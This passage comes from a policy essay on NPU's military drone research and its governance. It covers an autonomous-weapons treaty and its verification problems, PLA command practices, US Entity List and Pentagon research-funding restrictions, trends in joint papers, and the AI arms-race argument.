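Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons worry first about civilians. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave them dangerously exposed. Supporters also worry that blame would be hard to assign. If a drone misidentifies a bus, its commander can blame the software and the programmer can blame the commander. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, adds that almost anyone could soon be able to get these weapons. Hosford's survey of the Chinese drone industry supports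 his point with the example of Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, a small company that advertises a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits a ten-inch quadcopter.

A treaty could allow some weapons that meet the American definition. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued for banning autonomous weapons that attack people or behave unpredictably, and for restricting the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate. In August 2026 it published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain (ICRC 2026). Under such rules, an anti-radar drone could probably stay in service, but its users might have to reduce its search area or flight time.

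The most serious practical objection is that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that does not. The difference can be a few lines of code, and an army could show inspectors one version and load the other in wartime. It would also have good reasons to withhold the code, because an enemy could use it to learn how to deceive the weapon. Outsiders have struggled to establish how many drones NPU's planned factory at Xixian was likely to build, and verifying software would be far harder.

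I think this objection defeats a treaty that depends on inspections more than it defeats a treaty as such.

The same convention has banned blinding laser weapons since 1995 without any inspection system, and armies have largely avoided them. But blinding lasers were never expected to give much military advantage, whereas autonomy lets a drone keep fighting when its radio link fails. States would therefore give up more under a ban on autonomous weapons, and would have more reason to suspect each other of cheating.

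### Whom the PLA trusts to decide

The PLA's command practices may restrain its use of autonomous weapons more than a treaty would. A Communist Party committee oversees major decisions in each unit, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. Since the PLA hesitates to let officers act alone, it might be even more hesitant to let machines do so.

PLA writers are debating how much freedom officers should have. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) counts at least four PLA Daily articles since July 2026 that favour more freedom for frontline commanders. In one of them, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin complained that forces in recent wars missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval "level by level". They proposed that units automatically gain more authority under sudden threat and lose it afterwards, but still wanted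 larger operations under central command. American analysts doubt that the Party will allow even this much extra authority.

All of this concerns delegation to people and may not apply to machines. A Party that distrusts its officers could find software attractive, because software has no political views and applies the rules that headquarters wrote. The approval chain also matters less for a weapon like the ASN-301 than for a pilot. Senior officers can approve the search area and the list of radars hours in advance, through as many levels as they like, and the drone needs no further approval after launch.

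## Export controls, research ties and the arms-race argument

Foreign governments can restrict some of the equipment, training and research money that reach the engineers who design the PLA's drones, and the United States has restricted all three for NPU. The measures were introduced in different decades for different purposes, and even together they do not ban all work with the university.

### The Entity List

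NPU has been on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence, since 14 May 2001. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (2001) added twelve Chinese organisations, including NPU. Exporters needed a licence to send NPU anything but the least sensitive goods. Washington's stated concern was missiles, not drones or AI, and officials were to refuse any sale that would make a "material contribution" to their spread. The licence requirement for Beihang University in Beijing, which joined the list on the same day, was slightly stricter and covered every item.

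NPU lost the exemption for less sensitive goods on 20 September 2016. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016) gives a technical reason for the change, not new evidence about the university. The United States was moving some encryption products into its lowest category of control, which would have let NPU and eleven other listed Chinese bodies buy them without a licence. To prevent this, the bureau required a licence for everything subject to US export rules.

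NPU was still on the list in November 2025, according to OpenSanctions' copy of the US government's screening data, which also includes the names of its Beijing research institute and Chongqing innovation centre. The licence requirement covers American instruments, components and controlled software, including those resold within China. It does not cover published papers, and American professors can still co-write them with colleagues at NPU.

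NPU's own listing matters less for advanced AI chips than for other equipment, because the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to all of China since October 2022. Washington has changed those rules several times. The listing matters most when the rules are relaxed, because a chip that other Chinese buyers may import still needs a licence for export to NPU.

Enforcement is difficult once chips are in China. In January 2024, citing Chinese tender documents, Reuters reported that Harbin Institute of Technology, which like NPU is on the Entity List, had bought six of Nvidia's restricted A100 chips to train a deep-learning model. Six chips are enough to train an image-recognition system for a drone, but far too few for a large language model. NPU may have had access to the same resellers, though Harbin's purchase is not evidence that NPU used them.

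### Is Aisheng on a list?

The drone company Aisheng does not appear to have its own Entity List entry. It is also missing from the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", published in June in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). That list includes Aisheng's owner, NORINCO, as well as AVIC and CSSC. It also names eight NORINCO subsidiaries, including Kiekert USA, a maker of car-door latches. Aisheng was probably left out because the law limits the list to companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States.

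A place on the Pentagon's list would change little for Aisheng. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* explains that it brings no immediate sanctions. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with companies on the list, but Aisheng had no prospect of selling it drones. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points to a more relevant risk, the separate American rules on exports to military end users in China. Those rules can also cover companies that are on no list, and a maker of military drones would struggle to argue that it is not a military end user.

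Aisheng's export-control status could change in January 2027. Under a rule from September 2025, any company at least 50 per cent owned by Entity List bodies would automatically face the same restrictions as its owners. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. When Aisheng was NPU's subsidiary, such a rule would have covered it through the university. Now its coverage would depend on NORINCO's own status and on any shares that NPU kept, so an exporter who still lists Aisheng as an NPU company would be checking the wrong owner.

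### Visas and research money

In May 2020 a proclamation by President Trump suspended entry on student and exchange visas for Chinese citizens who had studied at, worked for or done research for a body that supports military-civil fusion. Undergraduates are exempt. The proclamation names no universities and gives the Secretary of State broad discretion, but Murphy treats it as in effect a suspension for students, alumni and employees of the Seven Sons. It stays in force until a president ends it. An NPU graduate who wants to do a doctorate in the United States is therefore likely to be refused a visa, even if the subject is harmless. The restriction does not stop an NPU professor from working with an American laboratory by email.

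The most recent restrictions concern research funding. On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of foreign institutions that it considers a threat to the research it funds. The list includes NPU. Since October 2025, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution or uses its equipment. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* also warns researchers that working with anyone from a listed institution may harm their eligibility for federal funding. This warning could deter a professor from working with NPU even on a project that uses no Pentagon money.

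The list now covers much of NPU's research network. It includes the Air Force Engineering University, which is NPU's partner in the drone laboratory, and Xi'an Jiaotong University, which Murphy found to be NPU's most frequent Chinese co-author after the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Of the 130 institutions, 88 are in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*. The research firm Kharon reports that the list at first consisted mainly of the Seven Sons and a few PLA academies, and began to include civilian universities only in 2025. Shanghai Jiao Tong, a former member of the Seven Sons, joined it in July.

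On 17 August the department told 30 American universities to review their ties with listed bodies, ClearanceJobs reports. They had two weeks. According to The College Investor, each had to audit every foreign collaboration the department had identified and end those it considered problematic, or risk losing future funding. The University of Illinois told its researchers to use "extreme caution" before even continuing an informal collaboration. An administrator with that advice and a two-week deadline is unlikely to spend much time assessing whether an individual paper, such as one about turbine blades, is safe.

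Other Western countries have chosen different tests. Since May 2024 Canada's federal research funders have refused grants for work that advances a sensitive technology if anyone on the team is affiliated with an institution on a published list that includes NPU. A joint project in history could still get money. Britain vets individual foreign researchers and postgraduates in sensitive subjects through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, but publishes no list of banned universities. The European Union's 2024 recommendation on research security is not binding and names no country, so member states and universities make most decisions about NPU.

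### What happened to joint papers

Murphy used the Web of Science, a large citation database, to count the English-language papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that the Seven Sons published from 2013 to 2022, and sorted them by their authors' institutions. At NPU, 75.7 per cent of the papers came only from Chinese institutions, the lowest share of the seven. Beijing Institute of Technology was next at 75.9 per cent, and Harbin Institute of Technology had the highest share at 89.7 per cent. About one NPU paper in four therefore had a co-author at a foreign institution, compared with one in ten at Harbin.

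This does not make NPU the least military of the group. The database leaves out Chinese-language journals and secret research, so a university could do a great deal of weapons work and still look very international. It also classifies authors by where they work rather than by nationality, so a Chinese citizen at a British university counts as a foreign partner.

Joint papers between the Seven Sons and American institutions rose for six years and then began to fall in 2019, with the steepest drops at NPU and Beihang. The timing does not fit well with American restrictions as the cause. NPU was on the Entity List for the whole period of growth, and joint papers kept rising after the terms became stricter in 2016. The visa proclamation of May 2020 may have deepened the decline, but it came too late to have started it, and many of the papers that appeared that year would have begun as projects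 well before it.

The fall in joint papers has other possible causes. In November 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to prosecutions of several academics. Murphy cites a survey in which 65 per cent of US-based scientists of Chinese origin were worried about collaborating with China, and 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers. The pandemic then stopped most travel. Murphy calls the reason for the fall unclear, and he did not check whether joint papers also fell at Chinese universities outside the Seven Sons. If they fell just as fast at universities with few defence ties, measures against the Seven Sons probably explain little of the drop.

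Even if the restrictions caused a fall, that would not show that they had slowed the PLA. The ASN-301 first appeared in public in 2017, when NPU had been on the Entity List for sixteen years. The controls did not prevent that weapon, though they may have delayed it, made it more expensive or reduced its quality.

### Rating a university or judging a project

ASPI suggests that foreign partners start by assessing the institution. Its tracker gives each university one of four risk levels, and Murphy reported in 2024 that all of the Seven Sons had the highest, "very high". ASPI's *Help & Support* page lists rating factors that include supervision by the defence industry ministry, defence laboratories, partnerships with arms makers and past espionage or export violations. NPU clearly meets the first three. ASPI describes the ratings as a tool to help people decide, "not a blacklist".

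The case for caution rests partly on the PLA's past conduct. ASPI found that the PLA sent more than 2,500 of its scientists to overseas universities between 2007 and 2017, and that some hid their military affiliation. A host who could not identify a PLA officer is unlikely to detect a civilian professor's secret project. But those scientists were military personnel under orders, and most NPU staff are not.

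Murphy accepts that the risk is higher at these universities but objects to treating it as the same for everyone in them. He argues that universities should judge the project, the person and the field. He starts from a 1985 Reagan administration directive, under which the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible and the government classifies whatever it needs to keep secret. He also warns that exclusion would turn away talented students. Chinese citizens earned 17 per cent of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and some of the best applicants come from the Seven Sons.

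Both approaches have problems at NPU. A single rating for the whole university puts the management school in the same category as the drone laboratory. Judging by project requires information that a foreign partner often cannot get, since NPU does not publish which staff do classified work. Judging by field is easier in some subjects than others. In materials science, where NPU publishes most, a specialist can usually tell a study of bridge steel from one of missile heat shields.

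AI is much harder to sort into civilian and military because its methods are so general. A program that divides deliveries among a fleet of drones solves nearly the same mathematical problem as one that divides targets among a swarm. Once a method is in a journal, often with the code, NPU's engineers can read it even if no one there helped write it. American export rules generally do not apply to published research, and a rule that kept it from the few hundred engineers at NPU would also have to keep it from most engineers worldwide.

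Collaborators learn things they couldn't get from reading a paper, such as which approaches failed, how to prepare the data and whom to ask when the system behaves oddly. This help matters most in moving from a simulation to a working aircraft. Zhu and colleagues, in their review of anti-radar drones, thought the field was weak at this stage. Restricting joint flight testing or shared equipment would therefore probably achieve more than restricting joint theoretical work, though theoretical work produces more papers and is easier for an auditor to count.

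Institutional ratings are best used to decide how closely to examine research ties. Ties with NPU should get very close scrutiny in flight control, guidance, underwater vehicles and computer vision, and hardly any in law. Canada's rule comes close to this. But few universities have staff who can read Chinese laboratory websites, and ASPI has put most of its tracker, which grew out of Joske's study, behind a paywall. The tracker now covers 186 institutions, but only three full profiles are free, and NPU's is not one of them. A small university without a subscription may well rely on the Pentagon's list, which has no risk levels.

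### American universities build weapons too

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed the proximity fuze in the Second World War and still works on missile defence. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, which has built radar and air-defence technology for the US armed forces since 1951. A Chinese university that applied some of ASPI's criteria, such as defence laboratories and partnerships with arms makers, would rate both as risky partners.

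The main differences are in control and separation. No ministry supervises MIT as MIIT supervises NPU. Lincoln Laboratory is on an air force base, away from MIT's main campus, and its classified work requires security clearances, so a foreign visitor to MIT's biology department has no contact with that work. NPU may have similar barriers, and work on top-secret weapons surely requires some, but outsiders cannot see where they are. The comparison weakens the argument that weapons research makes a university an unacceptable partner, but not the argument that a partner should be able to tell which part of the university it is dealing with.

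### Does NPU show that the West must move faster?

The arms-race argument is that China's civilian technology serves the PLA, so the West must develop and field AI faster. In its June 2026 statement on military companies, quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Pentagon described military-civil fusion as giving the PLA expertise from companies and universities "that appear to be civilian entities". Richard Fisher of the International Assessment and Strategy Center made a similar point to Kharon about Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, neither of which is a military academy. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made the case for faster development in 2021, urging far more spending and armed forces that would be "AI-ready" by 2025.

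NPU is good evidence that university research in China becomes weapons, but it is poor evidence about civilian AI, because its drone work was military from the start and the ASN-301 needs no modern AI. Fudan, or a commercial AI company with a PLA contract, would be a better test of whether the PLA can draw on all of Chinese AI.

The scholars Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in 2021 that fusion was less complete than American officials believed, and that barriers between private firms and the arms industry remained. Later contract data partly support both views. CSET researchers reviewed more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found that state arms groups still led but newer private companies and universities also won a substantial share. NPU does most of its drone work with state bodies, which fits the older, state-led pattern.

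Military-civil fusion looks more complete under American law than it does in the contracts. Under the statute behind the Pentagon's list of military companies, affiliation with MIIT is enough to make a firm a "military-civil fusion contributor", and the June notice gives no other ground for applying that label to Baidu. But MIIT regulates so much civilian industry that few large Chinese technology companies can avoid dealing with it. Being one of the 188 companies on the list therefore does not establish that a firm's technology has reached the PLA.

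The argument that the West must move faster because the PLA uses this research also depends on what the West would speed up. Faster open research would help NPU as well, since its engineers read the same journals. Buying more air defences against swarms, or developing better tests of whether an autonomous weapon can tell a radar from a decoy, would not help NPU. Both are reasonable responses to the ASN-301 that don't require a race to build the most powerful AI.

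Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could start one and tempt the competitors to neglect safety. The recent exchange of blacklists resembles such a race in some ways. China sanctioned American companies after the Pentagon expanded its list of military companies in June. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, described the exchange to Kharon as "very much a war of blacklists", but said both sides were still showing some restraint. But NPU's drone programme is a weak example of the danger, because it began decades before the talk of an AI race.

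Restrictions could still tie the university more closely to the armed forces. A graduate who cannot get a visa for a doctorate in California is easier for a defence institute in Xi'an to recruit, and NPU already steers its students towards such institutes. Its employment figures from before and after 2020, broken down by degree, would help show whether restrictions have had this effect.
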